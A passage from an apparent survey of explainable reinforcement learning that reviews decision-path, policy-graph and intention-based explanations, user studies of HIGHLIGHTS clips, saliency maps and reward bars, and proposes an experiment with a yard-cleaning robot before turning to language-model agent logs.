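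An observer who has only recordings can still compare runs where the robot faced a similar choice, though a single twelve-step run isn't enough for this. If the robot walks through mud when that saves moves and avoids it otherwise, saving time is a plausible reason for what it did at step 2.

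## Getting moment-level answers from a model of the whole policy

Plan-property entailment takes its local answers from a global explanation of a task. Other methods do something similar for an agent's behaviour by fitting a simpler model to the agent's whole policy and using the part that applies to one state as a local explanation. The local explanation always agrees with the simpler model, but it is wrong for any state the model gets wrong.

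### Paths through a decision tree

A decision tree maps a state to an action through a series of yes-or-no tests on the state's features. The whole tree summarises the policy. The tests that lead to the action in one state form the decision path, which is the local explanation.

A decision tree for the yard robot could first test whether the robot's feet are muddy, and then whether the robot is next to the place it needs to reach. At step 3 the path would be "feet muddy, mat not adjacent, so move towards the mat". At step 6 it would be "feet clean, door not adjacent, so move towards the door". This answers the question of the observer at the window, provided that someone recorded muddy feet as a feature.

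Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Agent Behavior with Large Language Models*, turned such paths into ordinary English. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, tested a later version, which works as follows:

1. Fit a decision tree to the agent's policy with DAgger, an imitation-learning algorithm. DAgger runs the tree as well as the agent and adds the states that the tree reaches to the training data.
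2. Follow the tree in the state that the user asks about, and record the path.
3. Give a language model the path, a description of the task and a few examples, and have it write the explanation.

They say the method needs only observed states and actions. But DAgger also requires the actions the agent would take in the states the tree reaches, so someone has to be able to run the agent. The 2023 version fitted the tree to recorded runs alone.

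### Explorers mistaken for rescuers

The 2025 test used a simulated search-and-rescue task on a grid of 20 rooms. An engineer clears rubble, which may hide victims, and a medic treats the victims. Zhang and colleagues wrote the agents' policies by hand, so they knew the real reason for every move. Agents deal with rubble and victims as they find them under the Rescue policy, explore every room first under Search, and follow a set route under Fixed, ignoring everything else.

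The most revealing states were ambiguous, meaning that a searching agent and a rescuing agent would make the same move now but different moves next. GPT-4 wrote each explanation from one of three inputs, and an expert graded 20 explanations for each combination of input and state type. The table shows how often the explanations identified the agent's strategy.

| Input to the language model | Rescue, ambiguous states | Search, ambiguous states | Fixed |
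|---|---|---|---|
| decision path | 90% | 90% | 80% |
| sample of the agent's states and actions | 60% | 0% | 5% |
| nothing about the agent's usual behaviour | 70% | 0% | 0% |

When given no path, the language model treated agents in a rescue task as trying to rescue people. This was often right for the Rescue agents but always wrong for the Search agents. A test with only sensible, rescuing agents would therefore have made the inputs without a path look much better than they are.

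The paths were less useful for details. In the ambiguous Search states, the explanations named the room the agent was heading for only 35% of the time. The language model also tried to predict the agent's next action from its own explanation. For Rescue agents about to complete a goal, its predictions were right 40% of the time with paths, 75% with sampled behaviour and 65% with neither. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the path covering only the current decision. Once the engineer has cleared the rubble, the tests that led to clearing it show little about where the engineer will go next.

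The explanations also rely on what the path leaves out. If a path has no test for rubble, the language model can infer that the engineer is ignoring the rubble. That inference could be wrong, because the tree may not have needed the test to predict the action. Zhang and colleagues wrote in 2023 that the path contains rules the agent *may* have used, because the tree only approximates the agent's reasoning.

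### Grouping states that the agent treats alike

A decision path doesn't show what the agent expects to do afterwards. A policy graph does, because it links states by the probability of moving from one to another. Topin and Veloso (2019), in *Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, build one in which each node is a group of states that the agent seems to treat alike:

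1. Collect transitions, each with a state, an action and the next state. Discard those where the current policy would act differently, and group the rest by action.
2. Within each group, compute how important each yes-or-no feature is to the agent's value function, which estimates total future reward.
3. Split the group that has the most important feature into states with and without that feature. Repeat until no feature's importance is above a set limit.
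4. Link each group to the others by the share of its transitions that lead to them.

The importance of a feature f in a group is

I_f = (q₀ − q₁) × √(p₀p₁)

where q₀ and q₁ are the average values of states without and with the feature, and p₀ and p₁ are the shares of such states. The program ignores the sign when it chooses a split.

The local explanation of a state lists the features that the program used to assign the state to its group. According to the graph, changing one of these features would change how the agent treats the state, but changing any other feature would not.

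Topin and Veloso tested this on a manufacturing task with 15 items, some of which the agent needs to make others. The program classified individual features as important or unimportant with over 93% accuracy when given transitions from 10% of the states, and 98.7% when given transitions from 80%. If errors were independent, all 15 features would be right in only about a third of the states at 93% accuracy, and in about 82% of them at 98.7%. Predictions of later actions were consistently correct when actions had deterministic outcomes, but when outcomes were random, the predictions became steadily less accurate further ahead.

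Using the value function to group states can hide a difference that matters to an observer. At step 4 of both the yard run and the "no mud" run, the robot steps onto the mat and has seven moves left. If every move carries the same penalty, the two states have the same value, so the program would not separate them. The graph would then show muddy feet as irrelevant. They don't affect the robots' moves in this yard, but they could if someone moved the mat.

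### Intention as a probability

*Intention-aware policy graphs* (Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues, 2024) adds possible goals to a policy graph. The method needs only recordings of the agent's behaviour. The user chooses features that describe each state, and the program counts how often the agent takes each action in each state and what happens next.

The user then proposes desires. A desire d consists of a set of states S_d and an action a_d that would fulfil the desire in any of them. The agent's intention I_d(s) is the probability that it will fulfil d at some point, starting from state s. This gives

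I_d(s) = P(a_d | s) + Σ P(a, s′ | s) × I_d(s′)

The first term applies only if s is in S_d. The sum covers every next state s′ and every action a that doesn't fulfil the desire.

Suppose an observer records 60 runs in which a robot starts on the grass with muddy feet. The desire is to wipe its feet, which the robot can do by stepping onto the mat from beside it. The table covers the steps at which the robot's feet are muddy.

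| State | Times observed | What happens next | Intention to wipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| on the grass | 60 | 45 times to the mat's side, 15 times to the door | 0.65 |
| beside the mat | 52 | wipes 39 times, goes to the door 13 times | 0.80 |
| beside the door | 28 | goes back to the mat's side 7 times, goes in 21 times | 0.20 |
| indoors | 21 | the run ends | 0 |

Beside the mat, the robot wipes 75% of the time and otherwise goes to the door, so I(mat) = 0.75 + 0.25 × I(door). Beside the door, it turns back 25% of the time, so I(door) = 0.25 × I(mat). Solving these equations gives I(mat) = 0.8 and I(door) = 0.2. On the grass, the intention is 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.65, which matches the 39 runs out of 60 that end with a wipe. The published algorithm calculates these values by starting where the robot can wipe and passing probability back to earlier states until the amounts become negligible.

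The graph can then answer three kinds of question about a moment:

- **What does the agent intend?** The program lists every desire whose intention is at or above a threshold chosen by the user. With a threshold of 0.5, the robot intends to wipe when it is on the grass or beside the mat.
- **Why this action?** The program reports how the action changes the intention. Going from the grass to the mat's side raises it from 0.65 to 0.8, while going to the door lowers it to 0.2.
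- **How will the agent do it?** The program follows the states with the highest intention until the agent fulfils the desire.

The name "intention" overstates what this number measures, since a robot that crosses the mat only because the mat is on its route would have a high intention to wipe. Montese (2026), in *Explaining Agent Intentions*, points out that a low value is also ambiguous, because it could mean that the agent isn't pursuing the goal or that it can't reach it. She proposes comparing the value with a "potential intention", the highest value the agent could reach if it chose every action to fulfil the desire. In the example, the potential intention beside the door would be 1, assuming the robot can always turn back, so the low intention there reflects the robot's choices. Indoors it would be 0, so the intention there is zero because the robot can't fulfil the desire.

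### How much behaviour the intentions cover

In *Policy Graphs and Intention*, Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues (2025) use two measures that depend on the threshold. Interpretability is the share of time the agent has an intention at or above the threshold. Reliability is the average value of those intentions, which should be the chance that the agent fulfils them.

In the yard example, a threshold of 0.5 covers 112 of the 161 observations, so interpretability is 70%. Reliability is (60 × 0.65 + 52 × 0.8) / 112, or 72%. Raising the threshold to 0.7 leaves only the observations beside the mat, which lowers interpretability to 32% and raises reliability to 80%.

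The experiments used a cooking game in which two agents make and deliver soup. In one kitchen, a trained agent had an intention 77% of the time, with a reliability of 91%. In another kitchen, the reliability of an agent that acted at random also appeared high, but it had an intention less than 0.1% of the time. High reliability alone therefore does not show that an agent pursues the proposed goals.

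Reliability also can't detect a badly chosen set of features, because the program calculates it from the same graph that produced the intentions, not from new runs. A graph of the recorded yard run that used only the original six labels would treat the six "outside" steps as one state, so the intention to wipe would be 0.5 at all of them. The robot goes on to wipe after steps 0, 1, 3 and 4, but doesn't wipe again after steps 6 and 7. With a threshold of 0.5, the program would wrongly attribute an intention to wipe to the robot at steps 6 and 7, when it has just wiped.

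### A driving record and an emergency stop

In *Explaining Autonomous Vehicles with Intention-aware Policy Graphs*, Montese, Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues (2025) applied the method to 830 recorded drives of about 20 seconds each. They described the car's situation with eleven features, such as its speed and whether a pedestrian was ahead. They proposed safe desires, such as staying in lane or stopping for a pedestrian, and unsafe ones, such as ignoring a stop sign.

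At a threshold of 0.5, the car had at least one intention 75.7% of the time, with a reliability of 92.0%. Most of that time, the intention was ordinary lane keeping. The car intended to let a pedestrian cross at a crosswalk only 1.0% of the time, with a reliability of 83.6%. It intended to ignore a stop sign more often, 3.2% of the time, which could prompt a safety inspector to look at those drives. Some of these cases may occur because the features don't distinguish a pedestrian in the car's path from one in another lane, or a red traffic light from a green one.

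They then examined one drive. While the car was changing lanes, another vehicle cut in without signalling, and the car braked almost to a halt. At that moment, the graph showed an intention of 0.589 to change lanes to the right. When asked why the car would brake, the program answered that braking helped it change lanes to the *left*, with a 20% chance of raising that intention by 0.008.

This answer is useless, because anyone watching would say that the car braked to avoid a crash. The program couldn't give that answer because the desires didn't include avoiding obstacles or emergency braking. Montese later illustrated the method with a similar scene, in which the answer is that the car stopped because it intended to avoid a collision. The graph would need an extra desire to produce that answer.

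The 2024 paper includes a procedure for finding such gaps. The user looks for long stretches of a run where the agent has no intention or doesn't fulfil the one it has, then adds desires or features. In one cooking run, an agent that had no intention for about 80 steps turned out to be stuck waiting for its partner to pass a plate.

### Decisions that break an expected rule

In the driving example, the model did not match the car's behaviour, so it failed as an explanation. In *Identification of Unexpected Decisions in Partially Observable Monte-Carlo Planning*, Mazzi, Castellini and Farinelli (2021) deliberately look for such mismatches to find decisions that deserve attention.

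The planner chooses each action by simulating possible futures, without producing a complete policy. It can't observe the full state, so it works from a belief, which assigns a probability to each possible state. An expert writes a rule with blanks for the numbers, and a solver fills them in so that as many recorded decisions as possible follow the rule. Unlike the learner that Veronese and colleagues use, the solver doesn't choose the form of the rule.

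In one test, a robot had to choose its speed on a path whose sections could be clear, lightly obstructed or heavily obstructed. The expert expected the robot to go fast only when it was confident that the way was clear. The solver produced this rule from 3,500 decisions:

Go fast if P(clear) ≥ 0.910, or P(heavily obstructed) ≤ 0.013, or both P(clear) ≥ 0.838 and P(lightly obstructed) ≥ 0.132.

The rule failed on 33 decisions. Many of these were close to its limits, which suggests the rule was slightly too simple rather than that the robot made a mistake. The program therefore compares the belief behind each failure with a random sample of beliefs that fit the rule, and measures the distance to the nearest one. The distance runs from 0 for identical beliefs to 1 for beliefs with nothing in common. Only four decisions were more than 0.1 away. In the most extreme one, the robot went fast although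 it gave each of the three conditions a probability of about a third.

Mazzi and colleagues had given the planner a wrong setting to cause some errors, but this task was too large for them to compute the correct decisions. They could compute them for a smaller problem, where an agent listens for a tiger behind one of two doors before it opens the other. They compared their method with isolation forest, a standard anomaly detector that looks for unusual data points without using an expert's expectations. In the table, F1 combines the share of flagged decisions that are wrong with the share of wrong decisions that the method flags. AUC is the chance that the method ranks a wrong decision as more suspicious than a correct one. A perfect score is 1 for both.

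| Wrong decisions by the planner | F1, rule | F1, isolation forest | AUC, rule | AUC, isolation forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04% | 0.979 | 0.020 | 0.993 | 0.964 |
| 2% | 0.999 | 0.771 | 0.999 | 0.992 |
| 24% | 0.980 | 0.437 | 0.995 | 0.675 |

Isolation forest relies on errors being rare, so it did badly when a quarter of the decisions were wrong. When errors were very rare, it raised too many false alarms. Its accuracy in that case was still 99.0% because nearly all the decisions were correct, but a detector that never flagged anything would have scored 99.96%.

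The comparison shows how much a good expectation helps. The expert's template already specified that the agent should treat the two doors alike and be over 90% sure before opening one. If the template were mistaken, the program would flag correct decisions that surprised the expert. A flag is therefore a reason to examine a decision, but it doesn't explain why the planner made it.

### High average fidelity and unusual moments

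Researchers usually measure the fidelity of a simplified policy as the share of decisions on which it agrees with the agent. *ReShap* (2026), a study from November, still reports fidelity this way for decision trees and two kinds of regression model. Every decision counts equally, so a model can score well while getting a rare situation wrong.

Suppose the yard robot makes 1,000 decisions. In 20 of them it is beside the door with muddy feet, and it always turns back. Tree A would send the robot in whenever it is beside the door, but otherwise matches its decisions exactly. Tree B would correctly turn the robot back, but 50 times it would send it on a different route across the grass that is just as short.

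| Situation | Decisions | Tree A agrees | Tree B agrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| beside the door with muddy feet | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| everything else | 980 | 980 | 930 |
| total | 1,000 | 980 (98%) | 950 (95%) |

Tree A has higher average fidelity but is wrong every time the robot turns back, which is when an observer is most likely to ask for an explanation. If half of all questions were about those moments and the rest were spread evenly over the other decisions, tree A would match the robot's decision in 50% of the cases people asked about, and tree B in 97%.

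Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues give a similar example for policy graphs. An agent at a traffic light earns a reward only for going up on green, but the light is green just 5% of the time. One graph separates green from the other colours, while another merges green with yellow. The second graph can't represent the agent's most important decision, yet it scores better on average uncertainty about the agent's next action. The agent acts randomly on red, and this common but unimportant uncertainty dominates the average.

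A simplified policy's fidelity is also different from how well it performs. In *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025), a regression model agreed with a Ms. Pac-Man agent on 82.9% of decisions but played badly. A decision tree for another game, Road Runner, agreed with its agent on only 54.7% of decisions but played better than the agent. That tree might be worth using as a player, but its paths would often explain actions the agent didn't take. Small disagreements can also have large effects. *ORCAID* (2026), which fits rules to agents with continuous actions, suggests this may be why a surrogate's results were uneven on a balancing task.

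One remedy is to report fidelity separately for each action or type of situation. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Formula One Race Strategy* (2025) does this for a tree that decides on each lap whether to make a pit stop and which tyres to fit. The breakdown is important because, in a 57-lap race with two stops, a tree that never stopped would agree with the agent on 96% of laps. Rare situations still need enough examples. Even if a tree agreed with the yard robot on all 20 decisions beside the door, its true rate of agreement there could plausibly be as low as 86%.

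A simpler check for a single recorded moment is whether the path ends in the action the agent took. If it doesn't, the program shouldn't show the path as an explanation. The program should also warn the user if the state is unlike any in the training data, because a decision tree produces a path for every state. Policy graphs built by counting make unfamiliar states easier to detect, since a new state has no node. In one cooking run, the agent stood beside the delivery point with soup while an onion lay on the counter in front of it. The graph had never recorded that state and gave no intention for it.

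Even when a tree predicts the robot's action correctly, its path may not give the right reason. At step 4, a tree that only tests "is the mat next to you?" would correctly predict that the yard robot steps onto the mat, whether or not its feet are muddy. To find out whether muddy feet matter, someone would have to put a clean robot and a muddy one beside a mat that isn't on the way to the door, and see which uses it.

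## Testing what people learn from each kind of explanation

To find out whether an explanation helps a person, researchers have to compare what the person believes about the agent with what the agent does. Fidelity doesn't measure this, because it compares the explanation itself with the agent. Researchers usually show different explanations to different groups, give everyone the same task and compare the scores. The choice of task matters because each task measures something different.

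| Test | What participants do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Action prediction | say what the agent will do next | people may guess the sensible move without using the explanation |
| Choice of the better agent | pick one of two agents to play on their behalf | people can recognise skill without understanding the strategy |
| Description of strategy | say what the agent wants or pays attention to | someone has to write the answer key |
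| Fault finding | find out what makes the agent misbehave | sessions are long, so samples are small |
| Satisfaction | rate how clear, detailed or useful the explanation is | people may like an explanation that teaches them nothing |

Action prediction seems the most direct of these tests, but the results have been modest. *Local and global explanations of agent behavior* (Huber, Weitz and colleagues, 2021) reviews earlier tests of saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influenced a neural network's output. The maps helped people predict the decisions of image classifiers, but people were right only about 60% of the time. Two studies of reinforcement learning agents found no clear advantage from the maps.

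### Clips of important moments

The global explanation in most of these experiments is HIGHLIGHTS, which Dan Amir and Ofra Amir introduced in 2018. It summarises a policy as a few short video clips. A program goes through recorded runs, gives every state an importance score and makes clips around the states with the highest scores. The original score is the gap between the agent's best and worst action values:

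I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a), over all actions a

A variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV also skips states that look too much like ones already in the summary.

Suppose the yard robot loses 1 point for each move and 50 points for going indoors with muddy feet. On open grass, the worst it can do is waste a move and walk back, so the gap between its best and worst actions is about 2 points. Beside the door with muddy feet, the gap between turning back and going in is over 40 points, so HIGHLIGHTS would show that moment. If the robot is in this situation for 20 of its 1,000 decisions, five clips around randomly chosen states would have about a 10% chance of including one of them.

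Huber and colleagues had to change the score for the Atari version of Pacman. The game has nine joystick actions, some of which do the same thing, and two of their three agents were clearly biased against certain actions. Those two agents had therefore learned little about the value of those actions, so their estimates of the worst action's value were meaningless. The researchers instead used the gap between the values of the best and second-best actions.

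This change can select quite different moments. If the muddy robot beside the door could also step sideways, turning back might be only 2 points better than its second-best move. The new score would then rank this moment no higher than open grass, even though a mistake here can lose many points. The new score favours moments when only one move is good, whereas the original favours moments when at least one move is terrible. Both versions need the agent's Q-values, so an observer who has only recordings can't use either.

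### Important clips with and without saliency maps

Huber and colleagues trained three Pacman agents with different rewards. One played for the normal score, one earned points only for eating power pills, and one lost extra points when a ghost caught it. They recruited 133 people online and split them into four groups. Two groups saw five clips of important states for each agent, and two saw five clips of randomly chosen states. In each pair, one group also saw saliency maps drawn in green over the video.

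The maps came from layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the Q-value of the agent's chosen action back through the network one layer at a time until every pixel has a share. The shares add up to the Q-value.

Participants first described each agent's strategy and selected up to three objects that mattered most to it, such as ghosts or power pills. They then compared the agents in pairs and chose which one should play for them, earning a small bonus if they picked the higher scorer. The videos hid the game score.

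| Result | Random clips | Random clips and maps | Important clips | Important clips and maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score for picking objects | 1.50 | 0.73 | 2.50 | 2.55 |
| Better agent chosen | 54% | 65% | 70% | 71% |
| Satisfaction with the strategy task (1 to 5) | 3.17 | 3.12 | 3.63 | 3.52 |

Choosing important states helped. People who saw random clips without maps picked the better agent 54% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Huber and colleagues report effect sizes as rank-biserial correlations, meaning the chance that a random member of one group outscores a random member of the other, minus the chance of the reverse. For picking objects, the effect of important clips was 0.34 without maps and 0.58 with them. An effect of 0.34 means that someone who saw important clips would do better than someone who saw random ones about 67% of the time, counting ties as half. For choosing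 the better agent, the effect was 0.30 without maps and a statistically insignificant 0.13 with them.

The maps may have helped people who saw random clips choose the better agent (effect 0.21, p = 0.062). They may also have improved the written descriptions of people who saw important clips, raising the average score from 1.50 to 2.13 (effect 0.195, p = 0.088). Neither result meets the usual threshold of 0.05. But the maps seem to have made people who saw random clips worse at picking objects. The published one-sided test for improvement gave p = 0.965, so a one-sided test for harm would have given roughly 0.04. Nobody had planned a test for harm, so this result is little more than a reason to check for it in future studies.

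The improvement in people's written descriptions is also less impressive than it looks. Before the study, two of the researchers wrote an answer key that gave a point for saying that the agent focuses on the area around Pacman. The maps highlight that area, and most of the improvement came from people mentioning it. This shows that people could read the maps, but not that the maps accurately represent how the agent decides.

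Many participants ignored the maps. Fewer than a third of the reasons they gave for their answers in the strategy task mentioned the green highlighting, and the share was even lower when they compared agents. Some people in pilot tests misread the highlighting. They thought that an agent whose attention was spread widely must be good because it was considering more information, when it had not yet learned what to look at. When choosing between agents, participants with a background in AI did better with maps than without them, but there were only four or five of these participants in each group.

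### Important states with and without reward decomposition

Septon and colleagues kept the same four-group design but replaced the saliency maps with bars showing how much each type of reward contributed to an action's Q-value. After screening, 127 people took part in the study with the driving agents and 159 in the one with Pacman agents. For each pair of rewards, such as speed and staying in the right-hand lane, participants judged which one the agent prioritised or whether it was indifferent.

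The bars significantly improved scores in both studies, whether people saw important or random states (p = 0.014 and 0.018 in the driving study, and p < 0.001 in the Pacman study). Important clips without bars led to higher scores than random clips in Pacman (p = 0.002) but not in driving, where Septon and colleagues suspect that the agents' behaviour doesn't vary enough for the choice of clips to matter. They report no effect sizes, so it's hard to compare these gains with those Huber and colleagues found.

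Once people had the bars, choosing important states made no significant difference overall. It may have helped with agents whose priorities were close together:

| Agent | Random clips | Important clips | Random states and bars | Important states and bars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver that earns 8 points for speed and 5 for changing lanes | 18% | 26% | 44% | 55% |
| Pacman agent that slightly prefers blue ghosts to normal pills | 12% | 30% | 20% | 31% |

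Septon and colleagues picked out these cases afterwards, and the confidence intervals for the two groups with bars overlap in both rows. The Pacman results are also poor in absolute terms. Each question had three possible answers, so guessing would have been right about 33% of the time.

### Why one local explanation helped more than the other

Saliency maps and reward bars both divide up a Q-value, the maps among pixels and the bars among rewards. There are at least three possible reasons why only the bars clearly helped.

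The first difference is how the explanations were displayed. The maps flickered over a moving video, and one participant said that the green area needed to be bigger or more prominent. Septon and colleagues therefore showed the bars next to still images. But their groups without bars watched videos, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the bars from that of the stills. Other evidence suggests that stills alone would not have made the maps effective. Huber and colleagues describe a study by Anderson and others that tested reward decomposition and also saliency maps shown on still images. Reward decomposition significantly improved people's descriptions of the agent, while the maps had only a marginal effect (p = 0.086).

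Faithfulness may also matter, since the agent uses the numbers in the bars but not the maps. Huber and colleagues checked that their maps depended on what the network had learned, but found that the maps hardly changed with the action they were supposed to explain. Such maps can do little to help people understand why the agent went left rather than right.

The task probably made the biggest difference. Septon and colleagues asked participants which rewards the agent prioritised, and the bars show almost exactly that. One participant wrote that "the graph clearly shows the preference for normal pills". Huber and colleagues asked mainly about goals and skill, which the maps don't show. When a question was about what the agent was looking at, people with maps gave better answers. The bars might do much worse if people had to predict the agent's route, which neither study tested.

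### Liking an explanation without learning more from it

The reward bars helped people give better answers, but people were no more satisfied with them than with clips of important moments. *SySLLM* (Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir, 2025) found the opposite pattern with summaries written by a language model.

Their program describes 50 runs of an agent in words, step by step, and asks GPT-4 Turbo to summarise the agent's behaviour. They compared these summaries with HIGHLIGHTS clips in a grid game where an agent has to find a key and unlock a door. One agent could see far ahead, one could see only a 3-by-3 area, and one acted at random. Of the 192 participants, 75.5% thought the written summary was better for understanding the agent's overall behaviour.

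Participants then got one of the two kinds of summary and had to pick the matching agent from three short videos. Accuracy did not differ significantly on any of the three questions. The odds ratios ran from 0.58 to 1.39, so people with written summaries did better on some questions and worse on others. These results don't support the strong preference for text, though they don't prove that the two kinds are equally good. On the question about the short-sighted agent, people with written summaries were significantly more confident but not significantly more accurate.

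Some participants liked the text because they thought it gave the agent's reasons. One wrote that the agent sometimes turned at random corners and that "The summary explains why." But the language model was given only the agent's rewards and descriptions of its observations and actions. It had no access to the agent's network, so any reason in the text was a guess based on behaviour, like a rule learned from traces.

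The summaries were mostly accurate as descriptions. Six graduate students who work on reinforcement learning watched the agents, and Admoni and colleagues scored the summaries' points at 0.82 out of 1 for agreement with the students' judgement. All the relevant students rejected the point that an agent "frequently checks for walls". It sounds plausible, and a reader who hadn't seen the videos would have no reason to doubt it. Milani and colleagues warn about explanations like this, which can make people trust an agent without being based on how it decides.

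In the first of two studies in *Explaining the Future Context of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents' Decision-Making* (Towers, 2025), 26 students rated several local explanations of Atari agents. One kind showed a clip of a "skill", a stretch of behaviour that a program had grouped with others like it. The students rated these clips 3.3 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.5 for saliency maps. But when Towers examined skills that the same program had extracted from a Breakout agent, most had no distinctive sequence of actions, and they ranged from one action to several hundred actions long. The students couldn't have noticed this, and the survey didn't ask them to use the explanations for anything.

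### Clips of similar moments from the past

Towers's second study measured performance. It tested a local explanation that finds recorded moments similar to the current one and shows what the agent did next. A neural network turns each game screen into a list of numbers, and the program picks the recorded screen whose numbers are closest to the current screen's.

For the yard robot at step 3, the program should find earlier occasions when the robot had just left some mud, and show the robot walking to the mat. This works only if the comparison includes whether the robot's feet are muddy. A program that compared only the six original labels could just as easily pick a moment like step 6 and show a clean robot walking to the door.

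Towers trained four Ms Pacman agents, one each to eat dots, to eat power pills and ghosts, to survive, and to lose a life as quickly as possible. The last goal is useful because people can't identify it by assuming that the agent plays sensibly. In each question, 100 participants saw a game screen and an explanation of the agent's decision, and had to identify the agent's goal.

| Explanation | Correct answers |
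|---|---|
| clips of similar past moments | 53.0% |
| written summary of the rewards the agent expects | 34.9% |
| description of the agent's next move | 28.7% |
| saliency map | 22.5% |
| guessing | 25.0% |

People learned very little from the next move alone, partly because agents with different goals often make the same move. The yard robots likewise both step onto the mat at step 5. The clips show what happens after the move, which helps distinguish some of these goals, but they worked less well when goals overlapped. For the agent that ate dots, people chose "eat power pills and ghosts" slightly more often than the right answer.

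Participants were confident or very confident in 188 of their 400 answers about saliency maps, but only 24% of those answers were correct. When the agent was trying to lose a life, the most common answer from people shown the maps was that it wanted to eat dots. Towers suggests that people assume a highlighted object matters to the agent as it would to a human player. Confidence was a better guide to accuracy for the clips, where 57% of such answers were correct. Across all the explanations, a person's average confidence correlated only weakly with their accuracy (0.159).

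These clips are local because the program selects them to match one moment, but they also show people a sample of the agent's past behaviour, much as HIGHLIGHTS does. No group in the study saw a global summary, so the study can't show whether people needed clips that matched the moment or would have done just as well with any informative clips of the same agent.

### Asking for clips in temporal logic

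The closest thing to a test of temporal rules in this group of studies comes from Amitai, Amir and Avni (2025), in *ASQ-IT*. Their system lets people ask for clips by describing how the clip should start, how it should end and what should happen in between. People choose the conditions from menus, and the system turns them into an LTL formula over finite traces. For example, a user can ask for clips that start in lane 1 behind another car, end in lane 4, and include a moment when the agent is no longer behind a car:

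(lane 1 ∧ behind) ∧ F ¬behind ∧ F G lane 4

The system builds an automaton from the formula and searches a library of recorded runs for stretches that satisfy it.

Amitai and colleagues first tested whether people without training in logic could understand the queries. They recruited 40 people and analysed the answers of 38. Participants matched queries to clips or to written descriptions, with four options each time. On four of the six questions, about 90% were right. About 90% of the mistakes came from confusing "behind" with "in front of", or from misunderstanding or ignoring the condition on what happens during the clip. That condition is what makes a query temporal, so people may also have trouble with rules that contain "until".

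In the second study, 13 graduate students looked for a fault in a driving agent. The agent drove normally until it was in lane 2 and directly above another car on the screen, and then started trying to hit other cars. Four of the eight students who used queries identified the exact trigger, compared with one of the five who watched HIGHLIGHTS clips. With groups this small, a gap at least this large in favour of queries would occur about 32% of the time even if the two tools were equally good.

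The students' methods are more informative than their scores. Those with queries could test an idea by asking for clips that fit it, and six of the eight revised their first idea. Students with HIGHLIGHTS had to wait for a relevant clip to appear. One said that seeing 100 more videos would not help "because I need to refute". The HIGHLIGHTS students also complained that the clips tended to show moments just before a crash and did not always include the event that caused the bad driving. A similar summary of the "no wipe" run might show the robot going through the door at step 8 but leave out the mud at step 2.

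To refute the rule "the robot always wipes its feet after mud before going in", someone would ask for clips that start in mud, end indoors and contain no wipe. If the system found none in a large library with plenty of runs through mud, that would be good evidence for the rule. The students asked for a "not in" menu option, which would make such searches easier.

### What these studies leave open about rules and statuses

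All five sets of experiments use games or simple simulations, and most of the global explanations are clips. No experiment gives people a list of the rules an agent follows, or the status of each rule at a chosen step. Clips chosen for importance worked better than random ones, but that doesn't show that a rule summary would help, because viewers have to find the pattern in a clip themselves, while a rule states it. A rule may be easier to use than a clip, or easier to misread. People often misread the timed rules in the experiment by Siu and colleagues, but those rules were written as formulas, not ordinary sentences.

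The studies are also less independent than they appear. Ofra Amir, who helped to develop HIGHLIGHTS, is an author of four of the five papers, so similar tasks and questionnaires recur. This doesn't suggest a consistent bias in favour of HIGHLIGHTS, because two of those four papers use it as the baseline that a newer method is meant to improve on.

These tests may be easier than real use, because researchers usually give the agents different rewards so that they will behave differently, and then ask people to spot the difference. Someone supervising a real robot doesn't know in advance whether there is a difference to find, or which answers are possible.

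For statuses there is even less to go on, because the original papers on Rule Status Assessment include no user test.

### An experiment with the yard robot

An experiment could compare rule summaries and statuses using Huber and colleagues' design. Everyone would watch a short clip of a robot in the yard, and the clip would stop at a chosen step. One group would see only the clip, and the other three would also get a rule summary, a status display, or both. The rules and statuses should be in plain English so that the experiment doesn't test people's ability to read logic notation.

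The researchers should write the robots' policies by hand, so they know the reason for every move. One robot could wipe only after mud, another could wipe before every entry, and a third could cross the mat only when it is on the way to the door. Some clips should start just after the mud, so a muddy robot and a clean one look the same.

The published interactive program can't distinguish between the muddy and clean robots at step 3, so the status display would have to search for duties that began before the chosen step.

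| Question | Which explanation should help more | What the answer requires |
|---|---|---|
| Is the robot allowed to go straight in now? | statuses | reading the display |
| Someone moves the mat to the far corner. Where will the robot go next? | statuses | working out what the current duty implies |
| In a new yard, the robot takes a route without mud. Will it wipe? | rules | knowing the condition in the rule |
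| Which robot would keep the floor cleanest over a month? | rules | comparing habits over many runs |

The first question tests only whether people can read the display. The bars in the study by Septon and colleagues may have done well largely because that study asked questions of this kind, so the other three questions should count for more. If local and global explanations complement each other, the group that sees both should do about as well on each question as the better of the two groups that see only one. If it does worse, the extra material is probably hindering people.

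People should rate their confidence in each answer as they give it, and their satisfaction only at the end. The researchers should also record how long each answer takes, since the group with both explanations has more to read.

The groups would need to be larger than in most of the studies above. Detecting an effect of 0.3, about the size that important clips had on choosing the better agent, requires about 60 people per group for an 80% chance of success at the usual 5% level. Detecting an effect of 0.195, the possible benefit of saliency maps for written descriptions, requires about 140 per group, or 560 people in all. Huber and colleagues had about 33 per group.

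The third robot can be used to test for misplaced trust. If the mat lay on its route in every recorded run, a learned summary could correctly include the rule that, after getting muddy, the robot always wipes before going in. People who read that rule would probably expect the robot to look for the mat if someone moved it, but it would not. The experiment should measure how often people make this mistake, how confident they are when they do, and whether seeing an active duty to wipe makes them more confident.

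## Applying both views to the records of language-model agents

At each step, a language-model agent writes a message or a tool call, which is a request for a program to do something, such as run a command or search the web. The program's output then becomes part of the text the model reads before its next step.

The log of these steps is a trajectory, but it has no ready-made labels like "muddy", so a person or another model has to read each step and label it. Runs are also long. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, studied 5,851 sessions between developers and coding agents, with a median of 59 actions per session. Unlike the yard robot's trace, the logs also contain the agent's statements about what it is doing and why.

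### Explaining a prediction and explaining a run

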